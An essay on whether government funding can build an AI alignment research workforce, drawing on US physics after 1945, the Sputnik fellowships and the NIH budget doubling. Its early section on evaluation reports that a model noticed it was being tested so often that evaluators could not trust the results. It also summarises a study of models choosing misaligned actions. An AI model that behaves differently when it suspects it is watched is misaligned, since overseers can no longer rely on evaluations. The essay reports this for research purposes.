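# Can governments deliberately grow a research workforce for AI alignment?

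## What it takes to grow a research field, and how to judge the result

Governments have tried several times to enlarge a scientific field by paying for students, fellowships, research grants and institutes. The United States did this for physics after 1945 and for biodefence after 2001, and Japan did it in the 1990s with a plan for ten thousand postdocs, who are researchers with doctorates in temporary jobs. A few governments have now begun doing the same for AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems reliably act as people intend. Can this spending produce a research workforce, meaning the people doing research in a field at a given time, and do those people stay and do useful work after the money stops?

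The question has become pressing for alignment because AI is advancing quickly and most of the investment goes into making it more powerful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for faster public and private investment so that safety research can keep pace. Government money in particular would be less directly exposed to a crash in the value of AI companies, though tax revenue would suffer too if the crash spread to the wider economy. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the field's large private donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so that such a crash would also shrink safety budgets. One person Chen consulted passed on an estimate of a 10% chance of a crash within two years, but would have guessed higher.

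### Alignment, evaluation and capability research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended, including when they are more capable than the people overseeing them. A recent example is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Language models first learn from enormous quantities of text, some of which discusses how AI might behave, and the paper tested whether this discussion shapes the models that learn from it. The researchers had an existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, generate test questions from published writing on AI safety. Each question described a high-stakes situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action, usually presenting the misaligned action as a useful means to an end. The researchers concluded that discussion of AI can lead models to behave as it describes, whether well or badly.

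Evaluation means testing what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests models on 37 behaviours in six categories, including honesty. A model may say honesty is important and still lie to avoid admitting an error, so a good test puts the model under pressure instead of asking for its opinion. This is hard because the model may suspect it is being tested. Casper and Mindermann describe tests of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. Evaluation therefore needs researchers who can invent new tests as well as staff who can run existing ones.

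Capability research is research whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or useful. One example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines in its glossary. Developers reward a model in training when an objective check, such as verifying a mathematical proof, confirms its answer. This makes the model better at mathematics and programming, but does not necessarily make it more inclined to do what its users intend.

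Anyone funding alignment research has to distinguish it from capability research, and the distinction is blurry. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research must demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. This rule works in many cases, but not all. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a computer network demonstrates a capability, yet most people would still count it as safety work.

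The word "alignment" makes things worse because researchers use it for different goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three: that a system reliably carries out the tasks people give it, that its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society, and that a very powerful future system does not pursue goals hostile to human interests. Making a chatbot invent fewer facts counts as alignment research under the first goal, but someone worried about AI takeover may object to it because it makes the system more competent without making its goals safer. A ministry that funds "alignment" without defining it could end up paying for ordinary product improvement.

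### Five ways to pay for researchers

A PhD studentship, which covers a student's fees and living costs, is a slow way to add a researcher. A doctorate takes three or four years in Britain and usually five or more in the United States, and many graduates then spend further years in somebody else's laboratory. The training lag, which is the time between paying for someone's training and that person's first independent research, can therefore run well past the degree. In American biomedicine, *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that the average age of scientists winning a first main research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. Biomedicine is probably an extreme case, and students in computer science often lead papers of their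 own, but a funder who counts only the years of the doctorate will underestimate the lag in most fields.

A fellowship funds a person rather than a laboratory, and the holder usually chooses the topic and can often take the money to another host. Fellows who already have research training can start work within months, so fellowships suit people changing fields, such as a physicist who needs a year or two of salary to learn the problems of alignment. Fellowships typically last one to five years and come with no guarantee of a job afterwards. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* includes a proposal for a federal AI Frontier Science Fellowship to secure a supply of technical talent.

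With a research grant, the government pays a senior scientist to carry out a project, and the scientist hires students and postdocs to do much of the hands-on work. Governments can award grants quickly. For *The Alignment Project*, which typically offers grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, the UK AI Security Institute planned to make funding decisions less than four months after opening its call for proposals. But the main purpose of a grant is research, and training is secondary. The number of people in training depends on the number of projects, and nobody involved has much reason to ask how many jobs will be open when those people finish.

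Block funding gives an institute a lump sum for several years and leaves the hiring to its director. A new institute may need a year or two to find a director, premises and staff, and much longer to earn a reputation. In return, the government may get lasting posts, meaning jobs in the field that continue after the funding programme ends, as well as courses and equipment that a three-year project would not pay for. The drawback is that an institute is hard to close if its work turns out badly.

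Finally, a government can employ researchers itself. Freeman and Van Reenen put NIH's own staff at over 1,000 lead scientists and another 6,000 to 7,000 researchers, most of them with doctorates. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff. Direct employment gives a government people who work on its questions from their first week, which suits evaluation especially well. But experienced hires have mostly been trained elsewhere, and hiring an alignment researcher away from a university doesn't make the field any larger.

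### The arithmetic of growth

All five instruments act on two quantities, the number of people who join a field and the share who leave. Freeman and Van Reenen connect them with a formula that economists normally use for machinery and buildings:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − d)K(t−1)

Here K(t) is the number of researchers in year t, I(t) is the number who join that year, and d is the share who leave each year, through retirement or for other work. This year's workforce is this year's entrants plus everyone who stayed from last year. Studentships mainly raise I, and long-term posts mainly lower d.

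A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 10% of them a year needs 100 entrants a year to stay the same size. If a government wants 2,000 researchers in five years, the field needs about 344 entrants a year, because only about 590 of the original researchers will remain and some newcomers will also have left. The workforce would grow to 1,244 after one year, 1,464 after two, 1,662 after three, 1,840 after four and 2,000 after five.

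The field reaches its target of 2,000 in the sixth year and then needs only 200 entrants a year to stay at that size. Entry must fall by about 42%, which affects the students who were about to join. This happens purely because the field has stopped growing, even though nobody has cut it or lost interest in it.

How hard the landing is depends on the speed of growth and on how many people leave:

| Share leaving each year | Years taken to grow from 1,000 to 2,000 | Entrants needed per year while growing | Entrants needed per year to stay at 2,000 | Fall in entry |
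|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 344 | 200 | 42% |
| 10% | 10 | 254 | 200 | 21% |
| 5% | 5 | 271 | 100 | 63% |
| 20% | 5 | 497 | 400 | 20% |

Growing over ten years instead of five halves the drop in openings when the field reaches full size. Good retention makes the drop worse. A field that keeps its people costs less to build, because fewer entrants are needed to replace people who leave, but it also has fewer openings once it is full.

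The training lag also makes a surplus harder to avoid. Suppose training takes four years. The people who enter the field in year six started training in year two, when it had fewer than 1,500 researchers and every laboratory was presumably short of staff. Universities would have to cut admissions then to avoid a surplus. If they wait until the target is met at the end of year five, four more cohorts of 344 will already be in training for 200 openings a year, and around 580 people will finish with no post in the field. Freeman and Van Reenen add that fast growth costs more per researcher, because setting up five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as setting up one.

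Among other simplifications, the formula treats all researchers as equal and the number of posts as fixed. In practice, companies or universities may create more posts when there are plenty of trained people to hire.

### Durable expertise, glut and misallocation

The best result of such a push is durable expertise, meaning people, teaching and institutions that continue in the field after the push is over. The evidence for it is what remains some years after the special funding has ended, such as permanent posts, courses that universities still teach and pay for themselves, and former students who still publish on the subject. A count taken in the last year of a programme cannot show this, because the programme is still paying the salaries.

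A glut occurs when there are more trained people than research posts. Its signs are a high ratio of temporary to permanent researchers and a low share of newly trained people finding research jobs. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, the American life sciences had 0.54 postdocs for every tenured professor in 1987 and 0.77 in 1999. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of those in the 2000s to find positions in academic research. Scientists who leave universities for companies may still do valuable research, so a shortage of professorships is a glut only if other employers have no research for them to do.

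Misallocation happens when money or talent goes to research that is worth less than what it displaced, or that belongs to the field only in name. Displaced research is hard to observe because it was never done. Relabelling, which means describing existing work in a funder's terms without changing the work, is easier to detect because the same groups publish the same kind of research before and after the grant, with new words in the titles and abstracts. Alignment looks vulnerable to this, since Jha and colleagues find researchers applying the word "alignment" even to plain improvements in how well a system does its tasks.

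A single programme can have more than one of these outcomes. It might found several excellent institutes and still train twice as many students as they can hire.

### Why a rise in headcount proves little

Suppose the field of 1,000 does reach 2,000 in five years. If it was already growing by 10% a year, it would have reached about 1,610 without the programme, so the programme accounts for fewer than 400 of the 1,000 additional people. Some of those may have only relabelled their work, and others may have left a neighbouring field where they were needed more.

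Measuring the effect of government funding requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, which is difficult because governments choose fields that already look promising. In the research that Clancy reviews in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, increases in government research budgets come before increases in the number of new PhDs and researchers. The money may have created the researchers, but Clancy notes that a scientific opening could also have attracted politicians and students at about the same time. The economists who found this pattern tried to account for that possibility by controlling for the stock market value of innovative industries. They also used primary sources to classify every policy change in a 630-page appendix.

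The effect of individual grants can be measured more cleanly by comparing applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost. The two groups should be nearly alike in ability, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren that made this comparison for NIH applicants between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant had only a small effect on how much a scientist published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. The overall effect may be small because people who narrowly miss one grant often find money elsewhere.

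Even a perfect study of this sort would show little about the field beyond the successful and unsuccessful applicants, because a large programme also changes the prospects of people who never apply. It may draw students into the subject or persuade a university to open a department. We can't observe how the field would have grown without the programme, so we have to rely on rougher comparisons: the field's own growth before the push, similar fields that received no extra money, or the same field in another country. All of these overstate the programme's effect if the government chose a field that was about to grow quickly anyway.

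## American physics after 1945 and the Sputnik fellowships

American physics allows all three comparisons, beginning with the field's own earlier growth. According to Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012), the number of physics doctorates American universities awarded each year doubled about every 13 years between 1890 and 1941, more slowly than in chemistry, mathematics or history. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, faster than in any other field.

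The second figure somewhat exaggerates the growth, because it starts from a year when many potential students were still away on war service. Hecht's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts* puts annual output at about 150 just before the war and about 500 in 1951, a doubling roughly every six years. Even at that rate, physics was growing more than twice as fast as before.

In a lecture on the period, Kaiser (2020) reports that the American budget for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the war. By 1954 the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, supplied 98% of the funds for academic physics. These agencies wanted trained physicists as well as results. Henry Smyth, a physicist on the Commission, called scientific manpower a "war commodity" in 1950 and thought the country should stockpile it, according to Kaiser's slides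 for the same lecture, *Cold War Classroom* (2020).

A 1951 Commission memo proposed building one particle accelerator for every five nuclear physicists willing and able to use one, so the supply of people would determine the number of machines. In 1948 the Commission's scientific advisers had said that one very large accelerator would be enough, but the Commission built two to protect physicists' morale. This looks like misallocation, though the second machine may well have produced good physics. The Commission did at least have jobs for the people it trained. In 1953, 75% of the physicists who finished doctorates with its support went to work for it.

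Growth then paused. President Eisenhower cut military research spending in 1953, and Hecht puts output at 500 to 600 physics doctorates a year for the rest of the decade.

### The fellowships and the Soviet numbers

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Less than a year later, Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for fields Congress thought important to defence, including science, mathematics, engineering and the study of foreign regions. Kaiser calls it the first significant federal aid to education in a century. *The First Line of Defense* (Ponte 2016) puts less weight on Sputnik and treats the act as the culmination of nearly a century of development.

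In its first four years the act paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships, or 1,750 a year. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency for basic research, awarded 785 fellowships across all the sciences for 1955–56, 175 of them in physics and astronomy (National Science Foundation, 1955). It had given each field awards in proportion to its qualified applicants, rather than favouring fields with acute shortages (National Science Foundation, 1953). The new act was therefore larger and more selective among fields. It also supported half a million undergraduates and gave block grants to universities.

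Kaiser compares the 1,750 fellowships with the 2,500 doctorates a year that American universities were then awarding in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined, and concludes that the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences rose by 70% overnight. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the money went to the study of foreign regions, and some fellows would have found other support or failed to finish. Many of the fellowships were also meant to train teachers rather than researchers, judging by the title of the Office of Education's official history, Lindquist's *NDEA fellowships for college teaching, 1958-68* (1971).

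Supporters of the act argued that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers a year as the United States. The ratio came from the work of Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard, who, like Alexander Korol at MIT, was a Russian émigré studying Soviet education. The United States had more students in higher education, about four for every three in the Soviet Union, counting part-time and correspondence students. But roughly three-quarters of the Soviet students were in science and technology, compared with a quarter of the Americans, so the Soviet Union appeared to have about 2.25 times as many students in those fields.

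Both researchers warned against using the figures this way. A group that included correspondence students, who often had no access to a laboratory, made up a third of Soviet enrolment in 1955 and over half by 1960. Among full-time students the United States led by three to one, so if the shares studying science and technology were the same, the two countries were level. Korol thought the comparison so misleading that he refused to print the two countries' enrolments side by side.

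A worse problem was that the ratio of two to three counted degrees in engineering, agriculture and health but left out science and mathematics. When Kaiser dropped agriculture and health and added science and mathematics, the Soviet advantage fell by a factor of ten. In physics, the United States was graduating twice as many people as the Soviet Union. All of this was in DeWitt's published tables, but few of the people who repeated the ratio seem to have looked. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, used the ratio in radio addresses, and his handwritten notes show that he did not know where it came from.

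### How much of the growth did policy cause?

Physics grew rapidly again after the act. Annual doctorates rose from about 500 in 1960 to about 1,600 in 1970, and the number of universities awarding them rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970. The fellowships cannot account for all of this growth, because government spending on research and development tripled between 1955 and 1965, and professors hired many students on research grants. In *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, an evaluation for the White House, Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) concluded that four of the act's main provisions contributed to general upward trends.

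Britain and Canada are a rough comparison. Both had worked with the United States on the atomic bomb and had similar universities, and in both, physics grew faster than most other fields just after the war. In the decade after Sputnik, however, physics doctorates grew at exactly the same rate as doctorates overall in Britain, and nearly 20% more slowly than doctorates overall in Canada. The Soviet Union most resembled the United States, with the number of new physicists entering work growing by 10.7% a year between 1951 and 1974.

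American policy is a more likely cause of the second American surge than exciting discoveries in physics, which should have produced a surge in Britain and Canada too, since students there could read the same journals. Comparing the countries may still overstate the policy's effect, because American money attracted people from elsewhere. *Physics manpower*, Alpher, Fiske and Porter's summary of a study for the American Physical Society, published in January 1980, estimates that American physics had a net gain of more than 3,000 people with doctorates from other fields and from abroad before 1970. Some British and Canadian students who might have raised their own countries' figures may also have gone to the United States. And the comparison tests the whole American response to Sputnik, not just the fellowships.

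### Why the jobs disappeared

The American Institute of Physics ran a register at professional meetings to match young physicists with employers. Kaiser's slides give its figures for four years:

| Year | Job seekers | Jobs on offer | Seekers per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 449 | 514 | 0.9 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 | 3.9 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 | 16 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 | 20 |

These ratios make the market look worse than it was. Alpher and colleagues found that most of the young physicists they surveyed got their jobs through personal contacts or by writing to employers, and that few found them through placement services. But the market did get worse, since the register had recorded more jobs than applicants only a few years earlier.

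Physics doctorates peaked in 1971, three years after the job shortage became clear. Most of that year's graduates had started in the mid-1960s, when employers were still competing for physicists. By 1980 the annual number had fallen by 47% by Kaiser's figures, while doctorates in all fields fell by only 8%. Hecht puts the drop in physics at 37%.

Physicists suffered several setbacks in a short time. Pentagon auditors concluded that basic research in universities gave the military a poor return on its money, and in 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield amendment, which barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct military application. Students protesting against the Vietnam War often targeted physics laboratories because of their military funding. In the early 1970s, détente with the Soviet Union, a stagnant economy and high inflation led to large cuts in defence and education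 spending. Universities could also see from the birth rate that they would eventually have fewer students.

The military draft affected the supply of physicists more than the demand for them. For twenty years science students could postpone military service, which gave young men a reason to start a doctorate whatever the job prospects. The government ended these deferments for undergraduates in 1967 and for graduate students two years later.

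Even a constant budget would have left physics with too many graduates. *Mathematicians and Physicists* reports that 58% of physicists with doctorates worked in colleges and universities in 1951. While the number of physics departments was growing, much of the demand for new physicists came from universities that needed staff to train more of them. That demand ended when the expansion did. Alpher and colleagues estimate that around 1980 about 1% of physicists died or retired each year and another 1% to 1.5% left permanent posts for other work. They treat 200 new posts as growth of 1%, which implies a workforce of about 20,000. At those rates, a field of constant size would have 400 to 500 openings a year. Replacing staff who lacked doctorates would add about 240 more, but universities had been awarding up to 1,700 doctorates a year.

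### The cobweb model

Economists often explain such swings with the cobweb model, which assumes that students choose a field based on current salaries but don't reach the job market until years later.

Suppose that 1,000 physicists graduate in each cohort and employers pay them $100,000. Every 100 additional graduates push the salary down by $8,000, and every $1,000 increase in salary attracts 10 more students. A new government programme then raises the salary employers will pay for any given number of graduates by $36,000.

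| Cohort after the programme starts | Graduates | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | $136,000 |
| Second | 1,360 | $107,000 |
| Third | 1,072 | $130,000 |
| Fourth | 1,302 | $112,000 |
| Fifth | 1,118 | $127,000 |

The first cohort has already chosen physics, so there are still only 1,000 of them and their salary jumps to $136,000. This attracts 360 extra students. When they graduate, the salary falls to about $107,000, which discourages the next group, and the resulting shortage pushes salaries up again. The swings shrink until the market settles at 1,200 graduates earning $120,000. If students reacted more strongly, with 15 more enrolling for every extra $1,000, the swings would get bigger each time.

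The government in this example changes its policy only once, and the trouble comes entirely from the training lag and students' assumption that current salaries will last. In more elaborate versions, students estimate their future salaries instead. *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (Freeman, 1975) examines how the supply and pay of physicists adjusted to each other between 1948 and 1975.

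### Kaiser's speculative bubble

Kaiser thinks the physics boom looked more like a speculative bubble. He borrows the idea from the economist Robert Shiller, who defines a bubble as a period when investors' enthusiasm keeps prices high without any consistent estimate of what the asset is worth. In Shiller's account, exaggerated claims attract attention and then buyers, and the rising price seems to confirm the claims.

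Newspapers and officials were already repeating the exaggerated Soviet ratio before 1957, and Sputnik gave it a much larger audience. Elmer Hutchisson, the director of the American Institute of Physics, told colleagues that the satellite gave them an almost unprecedented chance to influence public opinion. The resulting law paid for more students, who needed more professors and laboratories. In *Why There Is a Job Shortage* (1970), Gruner recalled that everyone had believed the demand for scientists with doctorates was inexhaustible. People had even argued for bigger research budgets on the grounds that research trained graduate students, whether or not anyone urgently needed the results.

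The bubble account explains the size of the boom better than the cobweb model does. Salaries cannot explain why Congress acted on a ratio that left out physics, or why universities nearly doubled their number of physics departments in a decade. The bubble account explains the collapse less well. A financial bubble bursts when buyers lose confidence in the asset, but American physics lost its main customer, the government, when federal priorities and finances changed. That could happen without anyone discovering the mistake about Soviet graduates. The register also shows that the jobs of the early 1960s were real, though they depended on public spending that nobody had promised to continue.

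The two accounts suggest different precautions. If the cobweb model is right, students mainly need better information about their future prospects, and a government can help by expanding gradually. If Kaiser is right, someone should check that a claimed shortage is real before spending money to fix it. DeWitt's tables would have made that check quick in 1958.

### The failure of forecasts

Better information about future job prospects has been very hard to produce. In 1964 the American Institute of Physics reported that the country had 17,300 trained physicists for some 29,000 physics-related jobs in 1960, and projected that the gap would reach 20,000 by 1970. Hecht notes that it is unclear how many of the surplus jobs were vacant and how many were held by people without physics degrees. By 1970, there were too few jobs for physicists instead.

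The same thing happened again in the 1980s. From 1986 the National Science Foundation warned that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. Its study projected supply but not demand. The warning helped to bring annual physics doctorates back almost to their earlier peak, as did a revival of defence spending and fear of Japanese competition. After the Cold War ended, unemployment among mathematicians and scientists with doctorates reached double digits, and annual physics doctorates fell by 26% from their 1990s peak to 2002. Congress held hearings, and the Foundation eventually dismantled the division responsible for the projections.

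Kaiser quotes a National Research Council panel of experts that reviewed attempts since the 1950s to predict supply and demand for scientists and engineers with doctorates. The panel concluded that "accurate forecasts have not been produced". The cobweb model has worked for many other occupations, but neither the original model nor its refinements have accurately predicted the market for these scientists and engineers.

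Alpher and colleagues had already explained that a shortage or surplus takes years to change the number of graduates, and that research funding usually changes unpredictably before that adjustment is complete. Federal policy towards physics changed direction in 1953, 1957 and about 1967, while a doctorate took roughly five years. A surplus also changes demand, because employers start hiring people with doctorates for jobs that did not previously require one. This makes it difficult to count the jobs for physicists, even in retrospect. Alpher and colleagues therefore left such feedback out of their projections for the 1980s and simply extrapolated each component.

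### What growth did to teaching and research

The expansion also changed what physicists learned. In his slides, Kaiser compares graduate quantum mechanics courses at American universities in the mid-1950s. Courses that spent time on what the theory means averaged about 13 students and devoted 13% of their material to interpretation, while courses that concentrated on calculation averaged about 39 students and devoted less than 3% to it. Before the war, Caltech's oral examiners had asked doctoral students about the role of the observer and the nature of physical explanation. In the 1950s, students advised one another to memorise standard problems.

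Large classes are a plausible reason for the shift towards calculation, since 40 calculations are easier to mark than 40 essays. Kaiser finds no relationship between a department's style of teaching and where its students got jobs, which counts against the idea that employers demanded the change. Textbooks in western Europe, where enrolment pressure was low, kept their long philosophical sections. The evidence is still only a correlation, and universities that put more emphasis on philosophy may have differed from the others in many ways besides class size.

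The need to supervise so many students also affected research. In the mid-1950s a committee at Berkeley judged a theorist of limited value to the department because his work on the foundations of quantum field theory did not lend itself to doctoral theses. A department with many students to supervise will tend to favour topics it can divide into projects of predictable length, and a field can grow quickly for years without anyone pursuing its harder questions.

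Physicists also found it harder to follow one another's work. *Physical Review*, the leading American journal, grew from under 5,000 pages in 1951 to more than 30,000 in 1974. Influential members of the American Physical Society resisted dividing it because they wanted physics to remain a single subject. In 1965 the Society let members take only half the journal, and just 45% chose to keep both halves. The journal split into four in 1970. Some specialisation was inevitable, and a physicist who knows one area deeply may well discover more than a generalist, but the drawback became clear when physicists had to look for work outside their specialities.

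The new entrants also included a smaller share of women than before the war, even though the government was worried about a shortage of physicists. Women earned about 16% of American bachelor's degrees in physics in the 1930s and 4% in the 1950s, while their share of doctorates fell from 4% to 2%.

### Where the surplus physicists went

During the 1970s about 10,000 people with physics doctorates left the field, according to Alpher and colleagues. This was equal to about half the physics workforce, which was roughly the same size in 1980 as in 1970. Most went into neighbouring areas of science and engineering, where their training was still useful. Hecht describes physicists moving into computing and into optics, where many adapted their skills to lasers and fibre optics.

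Their careers turned out better than one would expect from the job register. Alpher and colleagues report a survey of nearly 400 junior faculty who had left 17 leading physics departments without tenure between 1962 and 1975. Of the 273 who replied, just over half were working at American colleges and universities in 1976, and only 12% had left physics altogether. Few had ever been unemployed, and more than 80% were satisfied with the professional challenge of their jobs. However, leading departments had already selected these physicists, and many had left those departments before the worst years.

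Later physicists had a harder time. A second survey followed physicists who had held postdoctoral positions in 1973. Four years later, a quarter were still in postdoctoral or other academic jobs without a route to tenure, another quarter seemed to have found posts that could lead to tenure, and half worked outside universities. Between 10% and 15% had left physics. Given the choice again, 30% would have studied something else, often medicine or engineering. More than 40% said their advisers had disparaged jobs outside universities, though many of them eventually took such jobs.

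Physics departments had also trained people in the wrong specialities for the jobs available. Optics, electronics and electromagnetism were among the most important areas for physicists in industry, but only 9% of 1,642 industrial physicists surveyed had written their theses in them. Half said their physics background was essential to their daily work, and nearly all the others found it useful. Their training had lasting value, though a shorter or more applied degree might have provided much of it more cheaply.

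American physics kept far more research capacity than it had before the war, including around 20,000 physicists with doctorates, well over a hundred new or enlarged graduate programmes and a set of national laboratories. The international literature kept growing after 1971, by about 3% a year compared with 12% during the boom. This large and durable expertise existed alongside a severe glut of physicists, but the field had trouble renewing itself. The chance that a new PhD would make a career in a department that trained doctoral students fell from 30–40% in the early 1960s to about 10% by 1980. A later National Academies assessment describes an ageing academic community, fewer physicists regularly doing basic research and a continuing loss of people to related fields.

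## The doubling of the US medical research budget, 1998 to 2003

Between 1998 and 2003, the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The United States had expanded physics partly because officials thought the country had too few scientists, but it expanded medical research for other reasons. According to Sampat's *Doubling Down* (2024), supporters promised drugs and devices that would reduce the economic losses from disease and help the life science industry grow. A larger research workforce was a by-product, but a substantial one because of how NIH funded research.

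A bipartisan group in Congress had wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, spending rose by 76% after adjusting for consumer price inflation, compared with 40% over the previous decade. The budget then rose by only 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, fell slightly in 2006 and stayed flat in 2007, while prices kept rising.

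### How a grant to one scientist hires several people

More than 80% of NIH's budget goes to research outside its own laboratories, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). The main type of grant is the R01. A scientist proposes a project, a panel of other scientists scores the proposal, and NIH funds as many of the high-scoring ones as it can afford. The university formally receives the money, but the scientist leading the project, called the principal investigator, uses it to staff a laboratory.

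Principal investigators are usually assistant professors or above. When one wins another grant, the laboratory needs more postdocs and graduate students, but the university doesn't need another professor. A budget increase therefore creates temporary jobs much more readily than permanent ones.

Research grants funded most of the growth in American biomedical training. *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs* puts the number of biomedical graduate students at 30,000 in 1979 and 56,800 in 2009. The number supported by NIH research grants rose from 8,000 to 25,500, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase. The number on NIH training grants, which are meant to train people, rose only from 4,500 to 5,800.

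During the doubling, the number of research grants rose by 37% and the average grant grew by 38% before adjusting for inflation, judging by the award totals in Freeman and Van Reenen's appendix. The effect on the balance between junior and senior scientists is less clear. Freeman and Van Reenen show the number of postdocs rising rapidly while the number of principal investigators "barely changed", but they also report that full-time senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13%, against 18% for postdocs in the biological sciences. Principal investigators and senior faculty are somewhat different groups, since not every senior professor runs an NIH project. Together, the figures suggest that the doubling made an existing imbalance a little worse, and that most of the imbalance dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when postdoc numbers were already rising quickly.

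Many of the new postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had earned their doctorates outside the United States. American universities could not produce more PhDs within a year or two, but laboratories could hire people whom other countries had already trained. Freeman and Van Reenen contrast this with the period after Sputnik, when most new scientists were American and the extra money pushed up salaries instead. Hiring from abroad quickly expanded the American workforce, but it can't have added much at first to the number of trained biomedical scientists worldwide.

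American students responded too. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that each additional student place funded by NIH was associated with about one additional new graduate student in the same year. Enrolment also rose by about 3.4% for every 1% increase in biomedical scientists' pay relative to pay in alternative careers. Students reacted to pay at the time they enrolled, as the cobweb model assumes, and showed no sign of anticipating pay six years later.

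A biomedical doctorate typically took more than five years, so these students graduated after the budget had stopped growing. From 2006 the number of new PhDs each year generally exceeded the growth in related jobs. The recession that began soon afterwards probably made this worse, because some professors postponed retirement. The estimates of how students responded are less reliable than they appear, because they rest on only eight annual observations.

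### Why a frozen budget felt like a cut

Most of NIH's outside spending in any year goes to projects already under way. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year, and every grant costs $1 million a year for four years. It can start 25 grants a year. If its budget rises to $115 million, it can start 40, because the extra $15 million can all go to new grants. If the budget then stays at $115 million, only the 25 grants that expire will free up money the next year, so new awards will fall from 40 to 25 even though the budget hasn't been cut.

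Something like this happened at NIH, where inflation added to the problem. Freeman and Van Reenen give these figures for new R01 projects:

| Year | Proposals submitted | Awards | Success rate | Average submissions per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 1.6 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 1.7 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 2.0 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 2.1 |

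By 2006 the number of new awards was almost back to its 1997 level, but scientists were submitting about 50% more proposals. The success rate for applications to continue existing projects also fell, from 49.4% in 2003 to 35.0% in 2006. There was a partial recovery in 2007 because NIH cut the budgets of existing projects to fund more new ones.

Scientists submitted more proposals as their chances got worse. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a simple model in which a scientist wants one grant and can write up to two proposals. Suppose the grant is worth ten times the effort of writing a proposal. If each of a leading scientist's proposals has a 90% chance of success, a second one helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds. The probability of that is 9%, so the second proposal is worth only nine-tenths of the effort it takes. If the chance of success drops to 70%, that probability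 rises to 21%, and the second proposal is worth about twice the effort.

Each scientist is acting sensibly, but the extra proposals take time away from research and from reviewing other people's proposals without creating any extra grants. Freeman and Van Reenen also suspect that scientists become more conservative, choosing manageable topics that a review panel is likely to approve. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

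First-time applicants had worse odds than experienced ones throughout. Their success rate fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006, while that of previously funded scientists fell from 35.1% to 23.6%. The experienced group's rate fell more, even proportionally, and both groups received nearly a fifth fewer awards. But the consequences were probably more serious for first-time applicants, because a first R01 lets a young scientist run a laboratory instead of working in somebody else's, and many who don't get one have to leave research.

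NIH's own laboratories weren't safe either. The number of principal investigators on its staff fell by 9%.

### Adjustment costs and the case for growing slowly

Freeman and Van Reenen conclude that NIH would have got more research for its money by growing gradually. Their argument depends on adjustment costs, which are the costs of changing size rather than of operating at the new size. A growing field has to build laboratories, recruit and train staff, and buy equipment, all of which disrupt existing work. If these costs rise faster than the size of the change, spreading the change over several years is cheaper.

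Economists often assume that adjustment costs rise with the square of the change. For example, suppose that opening n laboratories in one year causes n² million dollars of disruption. Opening ten in one year would then cost $100 million, while opening two a year for five years would cost $4 million a year, or $20 million in total. The slower plan would save $80 million that could pay for research.

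But the slower plan delays the research. Over five years, ten laboratories that all open in the first year provide 50 laboratory-years of work, and the gradual plan provides 30. Whether the saving is worth the delay depends on how large the adjustment costs are and how urgently people need the results. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge in an endnote that, apart from the usual discounting of future benefits, they ignore any advantage of getting research earlier. They add that a sudden jump would be best if most of the costs were fixed and irreversible, though they think this is unlikely. They cite studies that find large adjustment costs in research and development, but do not measure these costs at NIH.

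The surge also gave medical research more money than a gradual doubling would have. Starting from $14 billion, a budget that doubles over five years and then stays flat adds up to about $248 billion over a decade, while one that doubles steadily over ten years adds up to about $209 billion. The surge's supporters could not have relied on ten successive annual budgets to deliver the gradual version. Someone who expects political enthusiasm to fade might reasonably take the money while it is available and then try to spend it slowly.

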